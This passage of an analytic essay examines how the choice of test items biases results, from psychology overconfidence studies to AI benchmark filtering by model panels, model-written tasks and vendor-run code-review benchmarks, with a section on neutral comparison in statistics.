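Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions in the 1991 study were simply easier. Psychologists already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If difficulty fully explained the 1991 result, it wouldn't matter whether a researcher had chosen the questions or drawn them at random.

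Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of their city questions to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge questions, and students were just as overconfident on these. This showed that the topic wasn't responsible for the overconfidence. But it couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, because picking questions that students had often got wrong was itself a form of selection.

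The review offers a better test, because it includes random sets that happened to be hard. Juslin and colleagues took the random sets on which people got less than 70% right and matched them with selected sets of the same difficulty, so people averaged 65% right in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected sets and 5 points in the 12 random ones. This 5-point gap was smaller than the 8-point gap across all sets, but difficulty didn't explain all of the larger gap.

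They also argued that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence comes from how researchers measure it. Someone who gets half the answers right can't appear underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%. Chance variation in the percentage correct also creates a link, because the percentage is part of the overconfidence score. When they corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the link weakened by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They warned that errors in the two corrections could add up.

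Some overconfidence remains when questions are chosen at random, as the 5 points in the hard random sets show. Griffin and Tversky had also found it when they asked people to compare US states by voting rate or level of education, and people got only about half of those questions right. Juslin and colleagues reply that they found no study with random questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

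The way people reason may also contribute to overconfidence. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, proposed that people settle on the more familiar answer and then look only for reasons it is true. In two experiments, they asked people to judge each answer separately, as in a true-or-false test, and overconfidence fell. Their result suggests the choice of questions is not the only cause, but it doesn't show how much overconfidence would remain on randomly chosen questions.

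### When a representative sample misleads

Asher Koriat of the University of Haifa accepts that selecting questions at random can remove overconfidence, but warns that it can distort findings about whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Most studies find that people are more confident when they are right. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, argues that this happens because people get most ordinary questions right, so a representative sample contains few questions that mislead the majority.

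He compiled 16 experiments that included enough misleading items to test this, on topics ranging from geography to memory for sentences. Confidence was higher for correct answers on items that most people got right, but higher for wrong answers on the misleading items. Koriat then ran a new study in which 120 students answered 62 questions of each kind. Their average confidence was 70% on both, although they got 69% of the ordinary questions right and only 31% of the misleading ones. Across all the questions, their confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

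Koriat concludes that people judge an answer by how consistently the clues that come to mind support it. This usually works in everyday life, so a random sample of everyday questions would have made people seem to sense the truth directly. Only an unrepresentative set could distinguish between the two explanations. He adds that the right population to sample from depends on the research question, so a sample that is representative for one purpose may be biased for another.

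Deliberate selection worked here because Koriat stated what he was selecting for and reported the two kinds of question separately. He didn't present the 31% as a measure of how much students know. Bowman and Dahl accept hand-picked test items for the similar purpose of diagnosing one known weakness.

### What carries over to benchmarks

In both these experiments and benchmark building, the people choosing the items may know something about the likely results, and they have many eligible items to choose from. Liben-Nowell and colleagues produced opposite conclusions by choosing from only 1,081 words, and SWE-Bench++ had over a hundred times as many pull requests to choose from. Some builders also know much more than Forster's experimenters, who had only their hunches. ExpertCrowd-SWE's engineers, for example, saw a leading model's results before they finished writing their tasks.

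Benchmark builders who rely on intuition alone may be less able to predict results than experimenters in psychology. An experimenter can read two words and notice which one comes to her more easily, but an engineer can't try a task on herself to learn how a model will do. Researchers could easily repeat Forster's experiment with benchmark builders by showing them pairs of similar tasks, of which a model had solved exactly one, and asking which one it was. A builder who was right 60% of the time, and always kept the task she expected the model to fail, would lower the model's score on those pairs from 50% to 40%.

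The lesson about replication applies to benchmarks because they are also fixed lists of items. If ten laboratories run a model on SWE-bench Verified and get the same score, they confirm how well it does on those 500 tasks. They learn no more about other tasks than psychologists learned about other words by reusing the 1975 lists.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI benchmarks. Overconfidence is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and an ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure confidence. The closest equivalent is the percentage of correct answers, which was 8 points lower for selected questions in the review and 19 points lower in the first 1991 experiment, but the topics differed too. Models also acquire knowledge differently from people, so a question that misleads most students may be easy for a model whose training data included the answer.

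Benchmark makers also often choose hard tasks on purpose. Gigerenzer and colleagues considered hard questions reasonable for testing the limits of people's knowledge, but they objected to psychologists using them to draw conclusions about how people judge their knowledge in general. The same objection would apply to a claim about everyday programming based on deliberately hard tasks.

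## Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark makers who want hard tasks often drop the candidate tasks that one or more models solve. The ExpertCrowd-SWE team presumably did something like this when it selected tasks to be difficult for current models.

The usual reason for keeping the tasks that models fail is that older benchmarks have become too easy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between such high scores are hard to measure. Bowman and Dahl note that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a system's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as much test data. If people have to write and check every item, dropping the easy ones takes much less work than adding that much data.

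Some filters are much stricter than others. Phan and colleagues tested each question on leading models before its author could submit it, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. *ARCH-B* (2026) tried 2,200 automatically generated questions on four models. The 1,013 questions that at most two models solved became the main pool for manual review. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions with images, dropped every question that any of four models answered correctly. This and the removal of duplicates left 3,466 of 68,214 questions, or about 5%.

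When a benchmark keeps only the tasks that models fail, those tasks no longer represent the work they came from, and the models used to filter them are at a disadvantage.

### What is left after filtering

Dropping solved tasks lowers the score, which does no harm if readers know that the benchmark covers only hard tasks. But the kept tasks are the ones that certain models failed, and those aren't simply the hardest ones.

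Bowman and Dahl object that such a filter can remove whole skills that a task requires, just because the filter model has already mastered them. If a later model is worse at one of those skills, the benchmark may not show it. They also worry that the filter rewards developers for building models that are "different without being better". A new model can reach the top of the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the filter model, since the examples that would reveal its mistakes are gone. A developer could even try to produce such a model by avoiding the data used to train the filter model.

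Filtering also concentrates faulty tasks, because even a highly capable model fails a task whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate tasks have a wrong key and the filter model solves 80% of the other 95. It fails 19 sound tasks and all 5 faulty ones, so about a fifth of the kept tasks are faulty. If the model instead solves 95% of the sound tasks, about half of the kept tasks are faulty. A stronger filter therefore makes careful human review more important. *ARCH-B* acknowledges this problem and treats questions that every model missed as possibly ambiguous or invalid.

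Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how filtering affects model rankings. They filtered four English-language test sets with each of 18 language models, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered set. To filter a set, they trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few examples qualified for removal.

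Stronger filter models produced harder test sets for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After one of the strongest models had filtered the set, no model scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed, and the new ranking depended on which model had filtered the set.

Phang and colleagues suggest that luck explains much of this reordering. If all the models score between 35% and 45% on a test where guessing gives about 33%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. But luck doesn't explain why a model's rank fell by several places in almost every case, and never improved, when they used the same pretrained model to filter the test set. They had trained the filter and evaluation versions separately, so the two must have shared some weaknesses.

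Stronger filter models also left examples on which the original human annotators had agreed less about the answers. These examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Comparisons between models then depend heavily on the answers that people disputed most.

Much the same can happen when people write new examples while trying to fool a model. The test set ANLI was made this way, and its second and third rounds targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most models that Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. They had only two such test sets and two target models to study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from their filtering experiments.

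### Why a model's own vote cannot raise its score

Li calls the group of models used as a filter a panel and treats each model's result on a task as a vote. This makes it possible to prove that a model on the panel can't benefit from its own vote if its score comes from the same answers used for filtering.

A benchmark maker might test each task on four models, A, B, C and D, and keep it only if fewer than half of them solve it, meaning none or one. If none of the other three models solves a task, the maker keeps it whatever A's result is, and if two or three of them solve it, the maker drops it. A's result matters only when exactly one of the others solves the task. The maker then keeps the task if A fails and drops it if A succeeds.

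If an outside model, E, takes A's place, the selection changes only on tasks where exactly one of B, C and D succeeds and A and E have different results. Using A's results instead of E's adds tasks that A failed and removes tasks that A solved, so it can only lower A's score or leave it the same.

In this made-up example with 200 candidate tasks, A and E are equally good.

| Solved by B, C and D | Results of A and E | Tasks | Kept if A votes | Kept if E votes |
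|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | Each solves 20 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly one | Both solve it | 15 | No | No |
| Exactly one | Neither solves it | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly one | Only A solves it | 10 | No | Yes |
| Exactly one | Only E solves it | 10 | Yes | No |
| Two or three | Each solves 45 | 60 | No | No |

Either panel keeps 115 tasks. If A is on the panel, A solves 20 of them (17.4%) and E solves 30 (26.1%). If E is on the panel, the scores are reversed. Whichever model is on the panel scores 8.7 percentage points lower than an equally good one.

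Li proves the general result with an equation. Let $s_E$ be A's score when E votes and $s_A$ be A's score when A votes. Let $n$ be the number of tasks kept when A votes, of which $k$ are kept only because A votes instead of E, and let $m$ be the number kept only when E votes. Then

$$s_E - s_A = \frac{k\,s_E + m\,(1-s_E)}{n}.$$

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so $s_A$ is never higher than $s_E$. In the example, $k$ and $m$ are both 10 and $n$ is 115, which gives 10/115, or 8.7 points. The result holds for any panel, threshold and set of candidate tasks. KMMMU's rule is the extreme case because every filter model would score zero on the answers it gave during filtering.

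The proof doesn't cover a model's new answers to the same tasks. If A runs again, it may solve some tasks it failed the first time, and its vote could in principle even help it. But a model that failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so part of the penalty probably remains.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty by simulating panels from published results. Most experiments used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 coding tasks, and kept a task if fewer than half of the panel solved it. Others used MMLU and dropped a question if more than half of the panel answered it correctly. Li drew 100 random panels of each size. The penalty is a member's score when an outside model replaces it, minus its score when the same outside model replaces another member.

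On BigCodeBench, the penalty fell from 4.07 points with eight models on the panel to 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. In a larger panel, one vote is less likely to decide whether a task stays. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but the penalty fell more slowly on MMLU.

Filters in real benchmarks tend to use few models. KMMMU and ARCH-B each used four, and in Li's experiments filters of that size produced a penalty of about 6 to 10 points, which is easily enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

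Li also used BigCodeBench to test whether the penalty extends to new answers, because it presents each task in two formats. One gives a detailed description inside the code, and the other gives a shorter instruction in ordinary language. When eight models voted with their answers to the detailed version, they lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the shorter version. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, and with the formats swapped, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over to the other format.

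A benchmark team can't remove the whole penalty by rerunning its filter models with a different prompt. The two thirds of the penalty that disappear probably reflect luck and the particular wording, while the rest reflects lasting weaknesses of the model. The share may differ elsewhere, since both formats use the same tasks and models.

A panel's choice of tasks can also disadvantage related models that aren't on the panel. Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel on BigCodeBench. One kind had four members from the same line of models, such as Qwen. The other had only one member from that line, with the other three replaced by models of similar ability from other lines. Models from that line that were on neither panel scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the tasks chosen by the panels with four members from the line, relative to similar models from unaffected lines.

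The effect was below one point, which Li had decided in advance to call small, and it would matter only between models that are nearly tied. It was statistically clear for six of the seven lines tested. But Li compared only a concentrated panel with a more varied one, so the full effect of having any relatives on the panel could be larger.

A bigger panel doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it may include more relatives. As the random panels grew, the part of a member's penalty caused by its own vote shrank, but the part caused by its relatives stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU, and below that on BigCodeBench.

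These experiments used only two benchmarks and one published run per model and format. Li also drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs, often from the models they have at hand.

### The filter behind MMLU-Pro

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) presents a harder version of MMLU. The team dropped a question if more than four of eight models answered it correctly. The paper names all eight: four from Meta's Llama 2 line, two versions of Yi-6B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. After this filtering, the team increased the number of answer options from four to ten and reviewed the results.

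Four of the eight models were therefore from the Llama 2 line, the only line whose failures alone could keep a question in the benchmark. If all four failed, at most four correct answers remained, which was not enough to drop the question.

Li looked for traces of this in the 6,580 original MMLU questions that remain in MMLU-Pro. Five of the filter models had published results on the original four-option versions. On the kept questions, they scored on average 1.68 points lower than expected from uninvolved models with similar overall accuracy. None of 53,130 other groups of five models showed such a large shortfall. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower than expected, Llama-2-7b 2.02 lower, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B about one point lower each, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher. These results came from different runs than those used to filter the questions, so this penalty too had carried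 over to new answers.

The result is less convincing on the ten-option questions that MMLU-Pro uses. The average loss was similar, at 1.57 points for six filter models, but about one in seven groups of uninvolved models lost at least as much.

Li also checked whether the models ranked differently on the kept questions than on the whole of MMLU. Among the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order. Random selections of the same size changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs. Most of the changes involved weak models whose scores on the kept questions were close to the guessing rate. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on those questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range expected by chance.

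The effect was clearer in models built on the filter models. When Li added 79 of these, 36 reversals were large enough to establish statistically, and in each one the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Llama-2-7b derivatives were compared with unrelated models, 315 of 770 pairs changed order, compared with 34 to 44 in random selections of questions matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer.

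This is consistent with Llama 2's four votes having had an effect, but doesn't prove that they did. The filter models' original votes are not available, and nobody outside the team can tell whether the filter or the later review removed a given question. The matched selections were also slightly easier than the kept questions.

BigCodeBench-Hard shows no such disturbance. It consists of 148 BigCodeBench tasks, selected partly because fewer than half of a panel of models solved them. Compared with the full benchmark, these tasks changed the order of 935 of 11,628 pairs of models, but random sets of 148 tasks changed the order of between 615 and 975. With so few tasks, any effect of the filter is hard to distinguish from chance.

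The findings on MMLU-Pro matter little for today's leading models, which are far stronger than Llama 2 and mostly unrelated to it. The risk of bias is greater when a new benchmark uses current models to filter its tasks and then ranks the same models or their close successors.

### Filters that look for defects

Some teams use models to find bad questions instead of easy ones. In many multiple-choice tests, for example, a model can pick the right answer from the options alone, because the wrong ones sound implausible. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove such questions from a set of 11,990 used to examine candidates for Ukraine's appeal courts. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the question if the model picked the right answer at least five times.

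On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku got 20.4% right without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still got 51.5%, so the filter had removed the defect only for Haiku, the model used to detect it. Haiku scored below chance because the filter had kept the questions Haiku guessed wrong, which is the same kind of penalty that Li describes.

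The filter did help. Nearly all of the other models tested guessed far more answers correctly on the questions it removed than on those it kept. Most of 18 other models were also close to chance on the kept questions after Ovcharov corrected for a preference for certain positions, such as always choosing the first option. Only four did clearly better, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A benchmark filtered with a cheap model may therefore still contain questions that can be guessed by the strongest models, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

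### Tasks that models write

Some builders go further and have a model write the tasks. This could favour the model, just as human authors can favour what they know. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models handle less well, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. In one version of the experiment, the model that had written the texts also scored the translations, and in the other, a separate program did.

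They ranked the three translations of each text from 1 to 3. A model's "self-bias" is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means it did better on its own test.

| Who judged the translations | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model that wrote the texts | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

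When the models both wrote and judged the tests, each ranked itself first on average. Xu and colleagues say that writing the tests alone can change the ranking, but the changes they report in detail come from models that did both. For Gemini and Claude, the change from writing alone was much smaller, at about a tenth of a place.

The bias from writing alone depended heavily on the language of the texts, and was close to zero when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. The bias seems to arise because models write in a narrow, repetitive style in languages they know poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. The bias was also smaller on each model's 50 most varied texts than on its 50 least varied.

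The models also adapted the texts to their own abilities, writing texts that were easier to translate when they had to provide a reference translation with each one. For Gemini's texts in Bemba, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Asking whoever writes a task to also provide its solution may therefore steer them away from tasks they can't solve.

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) found no significant advantage for models on tasks from their own vendor. The benchmark has 240 questions about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. For instance, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1" in one common system, where ">1" means 2.0.0 or later. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each proposed 60 questions, and the other 60 came from official software tests. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to determine the correct ones.

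Six models answered questions from their own vendor and from the other two vendors. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage on its own vendor's questions, scoring 84.4% against 74.4% on the others, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on its own vendor's questions, scoring 70.0% against 83.9%.

This result is weaker evidence against self-bias than it may seem. With only 60 questions from each vendor, the margin of error on GPT-4.1's gap is about 12 points, so the test could miss a substantial advantage. The other five models all scored higher on their own vendor's questions, by 3 to 10 points. But the comparison doesn't account for some vendors' questions being harder for every model. If Gemini's questions were the hardest, Gemini would do worse on its own set and the other five would do better on theirs, which is the pattern Chen and Liu found.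 The results are therefore consistent with either a modest self-bias or none.

The two studies may not conflict, because a paragraph in Bemba carries a lot of its author's style and so leaves much more room for self-bias than a version number or a short formula, which carry almost none. The near-zero bias for English texts suggests that style matters even within translation. Chen and Liu also gave their models no incentive to favor questions they could answer, since the instructions asked for hard questions and the models' own answers didn't count. Neither study found a large effect from a model writing the tasks when something other than that model decided what was correct. The largest biases appeared when the same model wrote the test and judged the results.

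Some builders use a model to filter model-written tasks. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), gpt-oss-120b both generates research questions and filters them for difficulty. When the benchmark's makers repeated the filtering with a weaker Llama model, 78.8% of the questions kept by gpt-oss-120b were kept again. They conclude that the choice of filter model only sets how hard the benchmark is. But a weaker model will usually fail the questions that a strong model fails, so a high overlap is unsurprising, and the choice still affected about a fifth of the questions. A model of similar strength from another developer would have been a better test. Writing the questions may raise gpt-oss-120b's score while filtering them lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

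## When the evaluator has a product or method in the comparison

Many benchmarks come from companies that sell one of the products in the comparison. AI code review tools are a useful example of how this can affect the results, because their makers have repeatedly tested each other's products and published details. These tools read a pull request and comment on the problems they find. To test one, an evaluator needs a set of code changes and an answer key listing the real problems in them.

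### Fifty bugs from five projects

In July 2025, the company Greptile compared its own code review tool with four others. According to its *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)*, Greptile picked five open-source projects, each in a different programming language, and found ten pull requests in each that had fixed a bug. It traced each bug to the change that had introduced it, submitted that change again as a new pull request and ran all five tools on it with their default settings. A tool got credit if it commented on the faulty code and explained the problem. Greptile's tool caught 41 of the 50 bugs (82%), and the runner-up, Cursor's Bugbot, caught 29 (58%).

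With only 50 bugs, the 95% interval for a score of 41 is wide, from about 69% to 90%. Still, chance probably doesn't explain Greptile's lead over Cursor on bugs like these. Even with the least overlap their totals allow (21 bugs caught only by Greptile and 9 only by Cursor), two equally good tools would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time.

Greptile calls this an "independent evaluation", although it chose the projects, the bugs and the scoring rule. Two of its decisions probably helped its own product. First, it left out changes confined to a single file. Butler (2026), in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*, describes the product as understanding a change in the context of the entire codebase, an ability that matters least when everything relevant is in one file. Second, the scoring ignored false alarms, so extra comments gave a tool more chances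 to hit the known bug without lowering its score. Greptile rated its own tool's noise, measured by the number of comments, as high.

Both decisions are defensible, because bugs that involve several files are worth testing and counting false alarms would have required a complete answer key. But engineers who believe that a reviewer must understand the whole codebase will build a product that does this and a test that requires it, without intending any bias.

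### The same changes with a longer answer key

Greptile's competitor Augment Code tested seven tools on the same collection of 50 pull requests in December 2025. Utture (2025), in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*, who leads the engineering of Augment's own review tool, objected that many of the pull requests contained real problems missing from the original key. Augment added these, and it also counted false alarms. Its *recall* is the share of the listed problems that a tool finds, and its *precision* is the share of a tool's comments that match a listed problem. The F-score combines recall $R$ and precision $P$:

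$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Tool | Caught in Greptile's test | Recall in Augment's test | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | not tested | 55% | 65% | 59% |
| Cursor Bugbot | 58% | 41% | 60% | 49% |
| Greptile | 82% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Codex | not tested | 29% | 68% | 41% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% | 36% | 39% |
| Claude Code | not tested | 51% | 23% | 31% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
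| Graphite | 6% | not tested | | |

Sampling error can't explain why Greptile fell from 82% to 45%. The lower figure is far outside the interval around 82%, and the two companies used the same pull requests. Both figures could still be correct, because 82% is a share of 50 bugs that Greptile selected and 45% is a share of a longer list. If that list kept the original bugs and grew to about 90 problems or more, Greptile's tool could have caught the same 41 bugs both times. For example, if the list had 173 problems, as a later version of this collection did, a recall of 45% would mean that the tool caught 78, which could be the original 41 and 37 of the 123 additions.

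The drop was uneven, however. Greptile's score fell by 37 points, Copilot's by 20, Cursor's by 17 and CodeRabbit's by only one. One would expect this if the original bugs suited Greptile's tool better than the additions did, which would mean that selection bias raised its first score. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the products had changed in five months and the two companies may have matched comments to problems differently.

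The choice of measure also affected the order. Greptile was still ahead of Cursor on recall but behind it on the F-score. The F2 score, a common variant that gives recall more weight, would put Greptile ahead by 45% to 44%. Augment's first place depends less on the measure, because Augment had the highest recall and the second-highest precision.

Augment's answer key is a more likely source of bias in its favour. Utture explains that the team reviewed each pull request by hand and checked the listed problems by "validating them against tool outputs". If an evaluator decides that a tool's comment is right even though it matches nothing in the key, and adds the problem, the comment changes from a false alarm to a success and every tool that missed the problem gets one more failure.

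Suppose tools A and B each make 100 comments and find 50 of 100 listed problems. The evaluator then adds ten real problems that only A reported. A's precision rises from 50% to 60% and its recall to 55%, while B's recall falls to 45%. The change is fair if the evaluator examined B's unmatched comments just as carefully. But if B had also reported ten real problems that weren't on the list, the gap would exist only because the evaluator left them out. Utture doesn't report how many additions came from each tool's comments.

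### Bugs inserted by a model

Qodo, another maker of review tools, thought both tests contained too few problems and neglected coding standards. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a test of 100 merged pull requests. A language model inserted violations of each project's coding rules, then added one to three bugs to each pull request. A final check found more problems, bringing the total to 580. Qodo entered two versions of its tool. Both had higher F-scores than all seven competitors, and the better one scored 60.1%.

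With one to three inserted bugs per pull request, there are at most 300 bugs, so the other 280 or more issues must be mostly violations of coding rules. Qodo's later survey of the field, *AI Code Review Benchmarks*, recommends the company's product to organisations that need review against their own standards. Qodo, like Greptile, built a test around what it had designed its product to do. It also had a reasonable criticism of earlier tests, as Augment did.

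Jai (2026) surveyed AI code review vendors' benchmarks of their own tools in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, written for DeepSource, and acknowledged that DeepSource also sells such a tool. In the survey, Greptile, Augment, Qodo, Propel, Macroscope and Entelligence each came first in their own tests. Propel did so on Augment's collection, where it reported an F-score of 64% for itself. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* compares its tool with seven others on 67 bugs from the five projects that Greptile had picked.

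Jai thinks designers favour criteria they understand well, often without meaning to. Selective publication could also lead to makers winning most of the published tests, even if each test were fair, because a company that finishes fourth in its own test has little reason to publish it.

### An independent benchmark with inherited tasks

The AI research company Martian built a benchmark to solve a problem described in its *Code Review Bench*: without a shared test, "every company grades its own homework". According to Butler, Martian says that it sells no coding tools and has no stake in which one wins. The benchmark has an offline part with a fixed set of tasks and an online part that uses recent public pull requests.

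The offline part consists of 50 pull requests from the same five projects that Greptile chose. Martian's overview lists the projects but not the source of the pull requests. Qodo's survey traces Greptile's, Augment's and Martian's offline tests to one collection. Bansal (2026), in *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark*, likewise writes that Martian started with bugs that two other vendors had curated.

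In *Stop "Vibe Merging"*, the blogger shmulc reports that Augment came first in the early offline results with an F-score of 53.8%, ahead of Cursor at 44.9%. After learning where the tasks came from, shmulc added that the result was less impressive because Augment had been tested on familiar tasks.

Augment led Cursor by about 9 points in Martian's test and by 10 in its own, which suggests that Augment ran and scored its own test fairly. But both tests used the same tasks and answer key, so any bias in them would affect even a neutral evaluator's results. The similar leads therefore don't show whether the tasks and answer key favoured Augment or whether it had the best tool.

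A tool's rank on a public test can change after publication, as Qodo's did. Its tool was fifth until Martian reran the test with a newer version, which came second with 47.9%. Later, a research preview called Qodo Extended took first place with 64.3%, while the version that customers could use was fourth, still with 47.9%. Since Martian publishes the tasks and the answer key, any company can check how a new version does before asking for a rerun. This helps developers find faults, but it also lets them choose which version to enter.

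In the online part, no vendor picks the tasks. Martian finds public pull requests where a review tool left comments and checks which comments match the developers' later fixes. But each tool reviews its own users' code, so the tools are not tested on the same tasks. Qodo points out that the measures are also indirect. A developer may ignore a correct comment, and nobody knows how many bugs everyone missed. A comment may also lead a developer to make a fix they would not otherwise have made, which raises the tool's measured recall.

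| Test | Source of the code changes | Source of the answer key | Who ran it | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | Greptile | Greptile | Greptile | Greptile |
| Augment | Greptile | Greptile, then Augment | Augment | Augment |
| Qodo | Qodo | Qodo | Qodo | Qodo |
| Martian offline, early 2026 | Greptile | Began with vendors' keys | Martian | Augment |
| Martian online, July 2026 | Each tool's users | Developers' later fixes | Martian | Greptile |

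Several companies can claim first place on Martian's benchmark because it has two parts, several measures and results that keep changing. During 2026, Baz announced that it was first in precision, and CodeRabbit announced that it had the best online F-score. Qodo announced first place on the hardest bugs and later first place overall in the offline part. Greptile announced the best online F-score in July, when CodeRabbit was fifth. These claims can all be true, but a buyer who reads only one will get a misleading picture.

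### Neutral comparison in statistics

Statisticians and bioinformaticians have debated this problem longer than AI companies have. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) observe that many comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, usually to show that it is better than the old ones. They consider these comparisons informal and biased towards the new method. Under their stricter definition, a neutral study focuses on the comparison itself, and its authors have about equal experience with all the methods and choose the design rationally.

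Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, call for neutral studies of methods that sort data into groups. As in code review, there is usually no list of correct answers to score against. They also suggest treating the datasets as a sample from a population of datasets, and asking what that population is, how the sample was obtained and whether it is representative. None of the code review vendors answers these questions about its tests. Greptile, for example, doesn't explain why it chose those five projects or how it found ten bugs in each.

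An evaluator with no method in the comparison has one less motive for bias, but still has all the same choices to make. Nießl and colleagues add that evaluators can form preferences unconsciously even in studies meant to be neutral, and that readers can check neutrality only partly, for instance by looking at which methods the researchers have published on.

### One study and 288 rankings

To find out how much such choices matter, Nießl and colleagues returned to a comparison that Herrmann and others had published in 2020. It tested 13 methods of predicting patients' survival on 18 cancer datasets, which combined clinical information with several kinds of molecular data. Nießl and colleagues kept the methods and their results but varied four decisions:

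- **Datasets (9 options):** all 18, or only those below or above the median in number of patients, number of patients with the outcome of interest, number of clinical variables or total number of variables
- **Performance measure (2 options):** one that also assesses the predicted probabilities, or one that assesses only whether a method ranks patients correctly by risk
- **Failed runs (4 options):** different ways of filling in a result when a method crashed or found no solution
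- **Combining datasets (4 options):** the mean, the median, the average rank or the number of datasets on which a method came first

These options, any of which researchers could defend, give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third even though it uses no information about the individual patient. Ten methods also came last or tied for last at least once.

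The rankings weren't arbitrary, though. A method that used only clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations, while some others did well only in a few unusual ones.

An honest researcher would not try all 288 combinations and report the best, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who favours one method and adjusts the study one decision at a time. This person starts with the original choices, tries each way of handling failed runs and keeps the one that ranks the favoured method highest, then does the same for the way of combining the datasets, the performance measure and the selection of datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

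The choice of datasets had an especially strong effect on the rankings. When the simulated researcher changed the datasets first, many methods got their whole gain from dropping about half of them, and the later steps added nothing. Opposite halves, such as the datasets with few patients and those with many, tended to produce the most different rankings, and the ranking from the full set fell between them. The performance measure also had a strong effect, and the choice of datasets mattered more under the measure that assesses probabilities. Once the datasets and measure were fixed, the other two decisions usually made little difference.

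Some of this instability is ordinary chance, because each half contains only 8 to 10 datasets. Ranks also exaggerate small differences between scores. The 288 combinations show what researchers could do, but not how often they do it. Nießl and colleagues are convinced that very few researchers intend to cheat, but they suspect that researchers often make such decisions after seeing the results, and readers have no way to check.

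Greptile and Augment had much the same freedom. Among the four tools that both companies tested, Greptile ranked first under its own answer key and measure, but second, behind Cursor, under Augment's. Neutral authors have as many options, but a company with a product in the comparison has a reason to prefer the options that favor its product.

### Funding and access

An evaluator can have a weaker stake without entering a product. The research group Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI used FrontierMath results to advertise its o3 model's abilities when it announced the model in December 2024. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the release. They add that OpenAI had promised only verbally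 not to train its newest model on the problems.

A promise not to train on the benchmark's problems would matter only if OpenAI had access to at least some of them. Training on them would be contamination, not selection bias. Access can also help indirectly, because a developer that knows which kinds of mathematics a test covers can train its models on similar problems without breaking its promise. A sponsor could also influence selection by deciding what kind of benchmark to fund.

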